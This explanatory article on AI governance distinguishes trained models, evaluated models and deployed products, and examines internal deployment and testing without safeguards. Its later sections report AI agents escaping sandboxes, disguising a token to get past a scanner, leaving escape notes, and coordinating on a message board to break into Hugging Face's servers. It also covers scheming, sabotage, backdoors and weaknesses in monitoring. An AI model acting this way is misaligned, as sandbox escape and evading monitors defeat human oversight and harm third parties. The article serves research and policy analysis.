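# The trained model, the model under evaluation and the deployed product as separate objects of AI governance

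## What counts as the trained model, the model under evaluation and the product

In AI governance, the trained model, the model under evaluation and the deployed product are three forms that the same AI can take. The trained model is what a developer holds on its own computers, whether or not outsiders will ever use it. The model under evaluation is a particular version that testers examine in a particular set-up before the developer decides whether to use or release it. The deployed product, which customers and the public receive, combines a model with instructions, filters, tools, monitoring and terms of use. Legislators, companies and safety researchers call all three "the model", often without saying which one they mean.

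In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The two share one underlying model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable is broadly available, and its filters block requests for exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Mythos has looser limits, and organisations have to apply for it. Whether "the model" will help write an exploit therefore depends on which product is meant, even though both use the same trained model.

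### Weights, checkpoints and the software around them

To run a language model, a program converts the text it receives into numbers, combines them with the model's weights (billions of numbers learned in training) and calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability is written p(next fragment | c, θ), where c is the text so far and θ is the weights. A company can therefore change its model's behaviour by training it further, which changes θ and affects every later conversation, or by changing only c, typically by putting a page of standing instructions, the system prompt, before whatever the user types.

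Training sets the weights in stages. In pre-training, the program predicts the next fragment across a very large amount of text, while an algorithm adjusts each weight to reduce the error. From time to time the developer saves all the weights, and each saved version is a checkpoint. Post-training then adjusts the same weights in further rounds until the model answers questions, follows instructions and refuses certain requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of capability gains to techniques that developers apply after initial training. One of these is to let a model use more computing power while it generates an answer, which need not change the weights.

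Safeguards are measures that limit what a model does or who can use it. Refusal training, a form of post-training that makes the model decline harmful requests, changes the weights. Filters, monitoring and access rules are outside the weights. A filter is a separate program, often a small trained model called a classifier, that reads requests and replies and blocks some of them. A developer who moves a model from one setting to another therefore keeps the effects of refusal training but not the filters.

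A language model only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it instructions and tools, carries out the commands it writes and feeds the results back. Anthropic gives an example from its launch of Claude Fable 5, an earlier model in the same line. Previous Claude models had struggled to play the video game *Pokémon FireRed* even with harnesses that supplied extra tools, but Fable 5 finished it with a minimal harness that passed it only screenshots. A score in that game measures the model and the harness together, so a reader who does not know the harness cannot tell how much of the score is due to the model.

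### The life of one invented model

Heron is an invented model, but its development follows the steps that laboratories report. Its developer first pre-trains it for several months. This produces the base model, which does little besides continue text. Given a question, it may well produce five more, since lists of questions are common on the web. It does not reliably refuse any requests. Only the research staff use it.

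Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The architecture, the fixed plan for how the program combines its numbers, stays the same, but the weights change with every round. The developer saves checkpoints 1 to 6 along the way. A later checkpoint is not necessarily better at everything; checkpoint 4 might write better code than checkpoint 6. Similarly, Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's documentation, that the outside evaluator METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research and development than the version Anthropic released.

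The developer also branches off a helpful-only version from one of the checkpoints and trains it to comply with any request. This version shares Heron's architecture and most of its knowledge, but its weights differ and it no longer refuses requests. Companies use such versions internally for research and development, where an unrestricted model is more useful to them, as Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*.

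Testers then load checkpoint 5 into a purpose-built test harness and run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from reaching other systems. They switch off the filters to measure the model's ability. The weights do not change during the test, but the prompt, tools and surroundings are new. A second group gives the helpful-only version a set of biology questions.

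Meanwhile the company's own engineers have started using checkpoint 5 in a configuration nobody has tested. The weights are the same as in the test, but the engineers' harness can read the company's code and start training runs, and any engineer with the right permissions can rewrite the system prompt.

The public gets checkpoint 6, whose weights are close but not identical to those the testers examined. The company adds a system prompt, filters, a web-search tool, logging, account checks and terms of use. The product may also contain other models. Help Net Security reports that when Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, Anthropic serves an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8; for biology the substitute is Opus 5. If Heron works the same way, some of what its users read comes from another model. A month after release, when the engineers have moved on to checkpoint 9, the company rewrites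 the system prompt and loosens a filter, which changes the product but not its weights.

### The three objects side by side

Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. The system must be doing real work there, so a tool that engineers are still building does not count. They also compare internal with external deployment on points such as configuration, access and visibility. The table combines their comparison with Anthropic's accounts of how it tests its models.

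| | Trained model, in use inside the company | Model under evaluation | Deployed product |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it consists of | Weights in any version, including helpful-only ones, often connected to company code, servers and other AI systems | One checkpoint, a test harness and a set of tasks, often in a sandbox | A released checkpoint with system prompt, filters, tools, monitoring and terms of use; sometimes fallback models |
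| Who can use it | Employees, sometimes a few invited experts | The developer's testers and the outside evaluators it invites | Customers, partners and the public, in some cases only after vetting |
| Which safeguards it carries | Often reduced ones; some staff can edit the system prompt | Whatever the test calls for: all, some or none | Refusal training, filters, usage limits, logged access |
| Who outside the company can observe it | Almost nobody, unless the company discloses or invites | Invited evaluators; later, readers of the published test report | Users, researchers, journalists, competitors and regulators |
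| Typical failure | The model or an employee misuses wide permissions, and outsiders never learn of it | The result misleads, because the checkpoint, the harness or the model's behaviour differs from real use | Outsiders get past the safeguards, or the safeguards block legitimate work |

Outsiders have almost no visibility inside a company. One exception came in 2026, when the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data at Anthropic and interviewing staff, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Anthropic had invited METR, and Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could publish about the pace of research. Outsiders can buy access to a product and write about it without the maker's permission, but the company decides who can examine a model in internal use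 and what they may report.

The failures in the bottom row are different enough that a model can do well in tests and then fail when staff use it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this happening with a model trained to work on tasks for long stretches. Limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned.

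### Where the model ends and the system begins

So far "model" has meant the weights and "product" the weights with everything around them. Common usage is much less consistent. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) is the main study of the problem. Sun and colleagues searched three academic databases for papers since 2012 that define the terms, screened 896 and kept 37. They also manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards, technical and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, and 43 of "AI model" and related terms, with some counted twice because both searches found them. The EU's AI Act places duties on the providers of "general-purpose AI models" but, according to the paper's abstract, never defines "AI model" itself.

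Part of the trouble is that the word "model" has changed meaning. Sun and colleagues trace most official definitions to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and through it to a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In the textbook, a model is a representation of the world that a program consults before something else decides what to do. The OECD kept that sense in 2019 and, in its wording at least, in 2022. By 2024 it described a model as a core component that draws inferences and produces outputs. Today's language models fit the newer sense much better, because it is hard to say what a chatbot that has gone through post-training is a model of.

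Sun and colleagues respond with two pairs of definitions. In the conceptual pair, an AI model is a computational construct that makes inferences from inputs and serves, or is meant to serve, as the reasoning or knowledge core of an AI system. An AI system is a machine-based system that takes inputs from a physical or virtual environment and whose outputs influence such an environment. On this view a model cannot be a system on its own, because it has no contact with any environment until someone gives it an interface.

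The operational pair of definitions is for deciding cases, and it covers only the neural networks that currently dominate the field. It defines a model as "trained parameters and their architecture", where parameters are the same thing as weights. A system is one or more models, plus an interface that takes inputs and returns outputs, plus the configuration that ties these and any other components together. A part belongs to the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. Weights meet both conditions, and so does an adapter, a small set of extra trained numbers that a developer attaches to frozen weights. A system prompt, a database that the model searches while answering, and the temperature setting, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of the next fragment, are not part of the model because they are not trained parameters. Architecture is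 the one exception. It is not a trained parameter, but it counts as part of the model because the weights cannot compute anything without it.

Filters are hard to classify. A filter that runs on hand-written rules is clearly outside the model, but a trained classifier has its own parameters. Sun and colleagues count such filters as part of a model "in some cases" in their table of parts, but treat output filters as parts of the system in their later discussion of EU law. Under another of their rules, trained parts count as one model when they produce a single inference together and cannot do so separately. A safety classifier usually works alone, so it seems to be a second model inside the same system.

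Under these definitions, Heron's checkpoint 5 is the same model in the sandbox and on the engineers' computers, but it is part of two different systems. What testers call "the model under evaluation" is strictly a system, because it includes an interface and a configuration, which can be as specific as those of any product.

Developers' labels do not reliably show which of these objects a document describes. Sun and colleagues observe that OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and switched to "system card" (a report on a model's testing and safeguards) with GPT-4. Anthropic made the same change between Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind still called its document on Gemini 3 Pro a model card, although it covers safety filtering in the product.

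Even a single document can draw the boundary inconsistently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the September predecessors of the 5.2 pair, presents them as two configurations with identical weights. The summary describes Mythos 5.1 as having more permissive safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, but a later page states that it has no safeguards and reflects the model's underlying capabilities. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, so "no safeguards" most likely means that it has no blocking filters but retains the refusal behavior in its weights. A reader who took the phrase literally would mistake Mythos 5.1 for a helpful-only model, which the same document lists as a separate version.

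A Shanghai court also had to draw this line in September 2025, when it convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a Chinese chatbot app, of producing obscene materials for profit. They had built the app on another company's language model and sold subscriptions. They argued that the capacity for sexual content was inherent in the model and that the app merely exposed it. The court looked instead at what they had added: altered system prompts, the configuration of the safety constraints and the design of the interaction. It took these as evidence that the developers had shaped the app to draw out explicit conversations. Sun and colleagues reach the same verdict using their own definitions, because changes outside the model had changed how the system behaved. The case gives those definitions only limited support, since the court reached its verdict without them. Sun and colleagues themselves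 say that the definitions mainly add a clearer way to separate harm that comes from deployment choices from harm latent in the model.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap in their test, which shows which part of a system someone has changed but not whether the change is big enough to make a new model. EU guidance suggests a threshold of one third of the original training compute. They doubt that compute is the right measure, because a small amount of further training can remove safety behaviour while a much larger amount may change little. Heron's helpful-only version, for example, might cost a tiny fraction of the original training budget, yet it is the version that matters most to anyone worried about misuse.

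### What a finding is a finding about

Risk depends on the combination of weights, safeguards, tools, users and surroundings. A test fixes each of these, and its result applies to that combination. According to Anthropic's figures for the first Fable and Mythos pair, as reported in Business Standard's *Claude Fable 5 explained* (2026), Mythos 5 had high success rates on offensive hacking tasks, while Fable 5, with its safeguards active, had almost no success. Both findings can be correct, but quoting either as a result for "Claude 5" could mislead readers unless the configuration is also given.

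Smaller changes also affect results. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in its public chat application, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests, with no change to the weights. The same change can also help one model more than another. When Anthropic gave its models files for keeping notes in the card game *Slay the Spire*, the files helped Fable 5 three times as much as they helped the older Opus 4.8. A tester who added the gain measured on Opus 4.8 to Fable 5's score without notes would have greatly underestimated Fable 5's score with them.

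A finding about one object can still be relevant to the others, depending on which part of the system it rests on. Knowledge is stored in the weights, so if Mythos can explain a dangerous procedure, anyone who gets past Fable's filters can reach the same knowledge. Anthropic's June 2026 system card reflects this in its judgement that "the unsafeguarded Mythos 5" could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That judgement is relevant to the public product if its filters fail, and to the trained model if someone steals the weights. Evidence that a filter works, however, is irrelevant to a staff version that runs without the filter.

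The test itself is also part of the conditions a model runs in. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Even if the weights, prompt and tools in a test all match the product's, the result might not hold for the product.

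The trained model, the model under evaluation and the product are roles, and one checkpoint can fill several at once. METR investigated three Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), their training runs finished between July and October 2026, and all three were unreleased when METR published on November 5. Within days Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz identifies as a variant of Model 3. METR had already tested an early version of it. Model 4, the newest, remained internal to the company.

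Definitions of internal deployment differ on whether it includes models that are also available to the public. Most require that only the developer has access, though *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that this exclusive access can be temporary or permanent. On a strict reading, a model stops being internally deployed on the day the public gets it, even if the developer's engineers keep using it with the same permissions and still without filters. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) drops the requirement because it would exclude many models that do safety-critical work inside a company while also being on sale. The choice matters legally because some duties, notably in the EU, begin when a company places a model on the market, and an engineer's copy of a released model may run under conditions that no customer sees.

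## The trained model in use inside the company

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, and they never release some of them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) classifies this internal use by how much work people delegate to the model. With the least delegation, an employee may ask the model questions to finish their own tasks faster. With more, the model does part of a project, and a person or another model decides what to do with the output. With the most, the model works as a virtual colleague that makes its own decisions on a whole project, or it replaces a team. The paper describes parts of its account as speculative because so little about internal use was public at the time. Companies have since disclosed a good deal more, partly because of problems that arose.

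### What staff do with the models

Coding is the best documented use. *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (Constantin, 2026) relays OpenAI's figures on its coding agent, Codex, including 137-fold growth in use by non-developers. At Anthropic, Claude writes more than 80% of internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. These figures measure the companies' overall reliance on AI, much of which may be on released models.

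Models also help to build their successors. They sort training data, write the software for training runs and carry out experiments. Transformer reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal AI code rose a hundredfold over six months. Kwon and Casper quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on Claude's "very active role in designing the next Claude". They also cite OpenAI's target of a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

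Security and safety teams also use their company's models, partly to guard against misbehaviour by its other models. OpenAI expects models soon to do most of its security work, including defence against other models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Automated investigators at the company already check other models' actions for unauthorised access or data theft. Stix and colleagues note that Google DeepMind expects AI to do the vast majority of the thinking that safety research requires.

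### Months of use before release

The standard historical example is GPT-4, which OpenAI's staff had for six months before the public did. Stix and colleagues found a few more. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024, a delay it attributed to caution. An Anthropic employee said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Meta ran TestGen-LLM, a coding tool, only on its own Instagram and Facebook platforms.

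The 2026 cases are harder to date because the companies disclose them piecemeal. Anthropic gave its staff the first early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24. OpenAI was running a model built for very long tasks inside the company by mid-May and still had not released it to the public in late July. Anthropic's Model 2, one of the three models METR later investigated, is more capable than Mythos 5, according to OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed Model 2 on August 14 and had no plans to release it.

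Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep models internal for longer. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a model that can do their work may be worth more inside the company than as a product. Keeping it private also prevents competitors from examining it.

### How internal use differs from public use

A company that runs a model for its own staff controls the computers and knows who the users are, so it can accept weaker safeguards in return for better performance. Kwon and Casper explain most differences in configuration this way. Stix and colleagues add a commercial reason, which is that a company loses customers and reputation when its product misbehaves but has less to lose when only employees see the failure. In 2025, Stix and colleagues could find no public evidence of which tools internal models had. OpenAI has since disclosed that its staff can connect a model to the wider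 internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

Access also differs. Some employees can rewrite the system prompt, and changing one line can matter a great deal. Stix and colleagues cite xAI's Grok 3, whose system prompt at one point included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Grok was a public product and the line became news, but a similar line in an internal tool might never come to light.

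Staff can also keep changing the model, because an internal tool has no customers who want it to stay stable from one version to the next. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it, connects new tools and changes its workflows throughout February. By March the January assessment may no longer apply, although no single change looked large enough to justify a new assessment. Staff can also split one assessed model into several variants that then develop separately.

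Applications inside the company tend to be more consequential than those outside it. Besides AI research, Kwon and Casper discuss the analysis of private user data. They quote Musk's plan for Grok to read every post and watch every video on his platform, more than 100 million a day, to match users with content. A model used this way influences millions of people who never interact with it directly.

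Kwon and Casper compare what regulators can see inside AI companies with what they can see in other dangerous industries. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial protocols before they start testing. AI companies have to tell regulators far less about the models their staff use.

OpenAI gave outsiders some access in November 2026, when it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to place assessors inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the things they may see include model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months there. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that the team will check, among other claims, that models have not attempted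 subversion during internal use. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the groups seem able to speak to employees and that none can read the company's Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

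### How harm can start before release

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* objected to how heavily company safety policies rely on testing before release. Such testing suits cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer, but a powerful AI model can harm people who have never used it, even before it leaves the laboratory. METR discusses theft of the model, misuse by employees and misbehaviour by the model itself. Stix and colleagues add a danger that passes from one generation of models to the next.

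A model's weights can be stolen as soon as they exist. They are files on the company's computers, and an intruder who copies them avoids the company's filters and can train away the refusals. The thief can then use the model for cyberattacks or weapons research, and the company cannot recall it. METR points out that this risk is unusually hard to reverse. Even if a company withdraws a product or tells its staff to stop using a model, someone can steal the weights as long as the company keeps them. Tests before release can show how much damage a thief could do, but they cannot prevent theft, and the weights may have been on a server for months before the tests take place. METR therefore wants laboratories to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and to secure their existing weights before making more powerful models. It concedes that transparency has a drawback here, since thieves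 are less likely to target a model they have not heard of.

An employee with the right permissions can, without breaking in, open a helpful-only version of a model or rewrite the system prompt of an ordinary one, and get help with something the public product would refuse. Stix and colleagues describe a slower variant in which the employee tampers with the training data of the next model so that it and its descendants stay loyal to that person. As METR says, testing a model after staff have started using it does nothing to prevent any of this. Earlier testing would help a little more, because the company could learn how dangerous the model would be in the wrong hands, and so how few people should have access to it. But no test of a model will reveal which employee means harm, and only limiting access and monitoring use address that problem.

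The model can also do damage even when no person intends harm. If staff give it a task and broad permissions, it may get around an obstacle in a way nobody authorised instead of stopping. A more worrying possibility is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. METR's examples include sabotaging research and copying its own weights to outside computers. If a company waits until just before public release to test the model, it is too late to prevent either problem during internal use. The company can instead test the model before its staff use it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in 2026.

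Anthropic reviewed the model for 24 hours before deciding whether staff could use it as an agent. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about twelve assessments in parallel, according to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the system card. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, so Anthropic let staff use it. The most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that Anthropic was worried about long tasks on networked computers. Such tasks are hard to reproduce in a test, especially within a day.

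IST adds that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and Anthropic described the final model as greatly improved. Staff were therefore exposed to the worst versions, which were never released to the public. *claude mythos preview system card*, a forum post, reproduces a passage in which Anthropic explains that the model was so reliable that the company often gave it wider permissions than its predecessors and checked on it less. This is reasonable if failures are rare, but it means that each failure can go further before anyone notices.

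The last chain starts when an internal model writes some of the code and prepares some of the data for its successor. If it introduces a flaw, the successor trains with that flaw, and staff then use the successor to build the model after it. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview treats two versions of this as separate risks: poisoned training data, and hidden weaknesses in code that would help a future misaligned model. Transformer describes subtler sabotage, such as fudged numbers or hints that mislead researchers. Even a model with no hatred of humanity might weaken oversight as a side effect of needing to keep running to finish its task. Transformer also cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI model had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints.

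The notes make this chain less hypothetical, though they are far from evidence of a corrupted successor. Testers might catch a flaw the successor inherited if it shows up in behaviour they think to look for. A hidden backdoor is harder to catch because it does nothing until something triggers it. If the older model also helped to write the tests or the monitoring software, those may be flawed too. Testing the older model at release may be too late, since code it wrote may already be in use, and a test tied to release won't happen for a model the company never intends to release.

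### OpenAI's long-running model

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI published the fullest account of a model going wrong while a company's own staff were using it. The model was designed to work on its own for very long periods. In May OpenAI had announced that it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. A limited group inside the company was using the model under monitoring.

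One incident involved the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way of lowering the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its sandbox blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour searching for a vulnerability, found one and submitted its entry to the public site.

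In another case, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved, and it tried to get their private solutions from the evaluation's servers. A scanner detected an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password, and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them only when the program ran, so the scanner never received the whole string. It stated in both its comments to the user and its written reasoning that it was getting around the scanner.

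OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed this sort of behaviour partly because the company had built them for models that work for shorter stretches and stop when they hit a barrier. A test that ended after twenty minutes would have found nothing wrong with a model that needed an hour to break out. Many of the controls also judged one action at a time, and splitting a string in two is harmless in itself. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, a weakness that only a long run can expose. The GitHub episode did take place during an internal evaluation, but one that measured how well the model could do research. *How we measure alignment* acknowledges more generally that nobody can put a model into every environment it might encounter.

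OpenAI paused access because of these incidents and others like them. Before restoring it, the company made four changes:

- It turned the observed failures into new evaluations, and found that models which improved on them also behaved more safely in real use.
- It trained the model to keep hold of its instructions over long runs.
- It added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who then decides whether the work should continue.
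- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The examples are a little more worrying than that rating suggests. In one, the model logged in to other machines belonging to the employee it was working for, and then tried and failed to get into colleagues' machines, without a good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. Replay is an imperfect test, as OpenAI admits, because the model may not try the same thing twice. The company restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention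 since.

### Whether internal use is the safer setting

There are good reasons to let a new model's failures appear during internal use, before a public launch. The company knows who the users are, it can correct problems quickly, and far fewer people are involved. OpenAI makes roughly this argument, saying that limited and monitored access let it see the problems, stop, and fix them before more people had the model. No law required it to pause. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon saw it as a good sign for safety that the company had withdrawn a system its staff loved, even though doing so hurt its own research.

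Knowing who the users are helps most against misuse by strangers. It did not prevent the GitHub submission, because no user had requested it. A company may also have many known users. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off. Whether or not any contractor misused the model, a company cannot know that many conversations as well as it knows the work of a small research team.

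The record on correcting problems quickly is better, but mostly recent. OpenAI closed the GitHub submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method. Six later record entries cited it, and another company's evaluation of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 produced an entry that built on it. In the Hugging Face incident of the same summer, models in a cybersecurity test had been out of their sandbox for more than 30 hours before they broke into another company's systems. When OpenAI later replayed the record of that incident, its expanded monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When a model in training reached the live internet in September, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person was looking at the alert three minutes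 later.

So quick correction is possible, but a company has to build it and pay for it. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use to run. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold after that. A laboratory facing close competition might decide to spend the money and time elsewhere, and outsiders would have trouble finding out. Even in OpenAI's case, the public learned of the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened, according to Transformer.

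The argument from small scale is the weakest of them because it depends on harm growing with the number of users. That is true of a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but much less true of an agent with access to a company's code and servers, which can do serious harm in one session. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were never on board. A model that few employees can access can also help train a successor that many more people eventually use.

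## Testing a model with its safeguards removed

A developer deciding which filters a product needs must first find out what the model can do without them. If the filters stay on during a test of hacking skill, they block most of the work, and the result mainly shows how well the filters work. OpenAI's July 2026 tests used ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks a model to turn a given software flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on what followed, the company's product filters would have flagged the answers as unsafe.

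Evaluators therefore switch the filters off and try to measure the most a model can do. The result matters even if nobody sells the unfiltered model, because users find ways past filters and thieves can copy the model's weights. Evaluators remove other limits for the same reason. OpenAI let some ExploitGym agents reason for far longer than its products allow. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents open internet access because a capable human attacker would have it, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

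With the filters off, safety depends on the sandbox, whoever is watching the test, and what the model learned in training about staying within its task. In the summer of 2026, these protections failed at several organisations within weeks of each other.

### How much the testers remove

"Without safeguards" can describe quite different models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company runs its cybersecurity tests without the classifiers and misuse monitoring that accompany its products, but the models keep their safety training, so they are not helpful-only versions. AISI also had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its own incident, it described the models as having "reduced cyber refusals", which could mean altered weights, a permissive prompt or missing filters.

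A developer learns little about its product when a helpful-only model attacks a stranger's server, because the developer deliberately trained away that model's reluctance. But if a model with its safety training intact does the same, customers may well be using weights with the same tendency, held back by the product's filters and instructions. The Anthropic cases are therefore more informative about the company's products than a helpful-only test would have been.

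Refusal training may also be the wrong protection here, because the models in these tests went beyond a legitimate assignment, and nobody had asked them to attack a real company.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few OpenAI employees used it.

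OpenAI's first notice called the research model "pre-release". A week later the company corrected this, saying it had never intended to release the model. A policy that requires testing before release might not have covered the model. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but not in the tested configuration, which lacked the filters, the product's system prompt and a second model that reviews risky actions.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. The table follows the chronology in its technical report.

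| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | In training runs, left notes for one another on a shared software server, then used it to reach the internet | An internal team saw some of this in late May |
| June 26–27 | In an ExploitGym test, took administrator control of the server | Staff on call traced an alert to the test and advised that it could continue |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the server until it failed | Found the administrator-level break-in, rebuilt the server and restarted cybersecurity tests |
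| July 8–10 | Regained internet access, set up a new message board and shared credentials they found online | Did not detect the activity |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face and ran code on 41 production servers | Did not detect the activity |
| July 16–17 | | Contacted Hugging Face, which had disclosed an intrusion, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| July 19–21 | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Received an alert on July 19, made the connection to Hugging Face on July 20 and told the public on July 21 |

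The alert that led OpenAI to the intrusion at Hugging Face came eight days after the first break-in and almost eight weeks after the agents first reached the internet through the shared server. By then, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion itself.

Some of the delay came from how OpenAI divided the work. One team had seen messages like these from the agents in May, but the people handling the July 5 outage did not know how significant the messages were. They repaired the server as they would after an ordinary security breach, which removed one route but left the agents' behaviour unchanged. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) concedes that the company should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

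The company's monitors, which read models' written reasoning, covered many training runs and most internal coding but not these evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Monitoring is a weak backup to the sandbox if an agent that escapes can also access the monitor.

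OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate on its premises for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had used the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Its handling of the early warnings was outside their remit, so that part of the history relies on the company's own account.

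The investigators also concluded that the agents had probably attacked Hugging Face mainly for information about the scoring program. OpenAI had at first described the attack as a hunt for the test's answers, but the investigators found that the agents could already work these out. The agents believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI's version made no such check, and the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

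The test itself contributed to this. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. An agent with an impossible task, training that rewards persistence and a large reasoning budget has a strong incentive to look outside the task. Some agents declined to join in and wrote that the activity was unethical, so the conditions did not determine every agent's behavior.

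### What the production harness changed

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model breaks into systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI compared the light, generic instructions it normally uses for research models with the harness and system prompt from its products. In preliminary experiments, the product set-up could reduce the rate of these break-ins to less than one percent of its baseline.

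That is a ratio between two rates. If a model broke into such systems in 20% of runs under the research set-up, it would do so in fewer than 0.2% under the product set-up. OpenAI reports the reduction but not the rates themselves. It also says in one passage that the harness was that of Codex, its coding agent, and elsewhere that it was ChatGPT's, so it is unclear whether the company tested one product or two.

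Even so, the experiment is good evidence that the harness and instructions around a model can together greatly change its behaviour. Someone who saw only the July test would have overestimated how often the same model attacks outside systems when the product's instructions are in place. But the harness and the instructions changed at the same time, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. It also cannot establish how the model behaves across the product's ordinary tasks, because it measured a reduction on only one benchmark, after the event.

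A hundredfold reduction may also be too small when a company runs tests on a large scale. METR counted about 700 attacking agents among the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, and a hundredfold reduction would leave about seven. The real effect could be better or worse than this arithmetic suggests, because the agents influenced one another. The board might never have grown with fewer willing participants, but a single agent started it.

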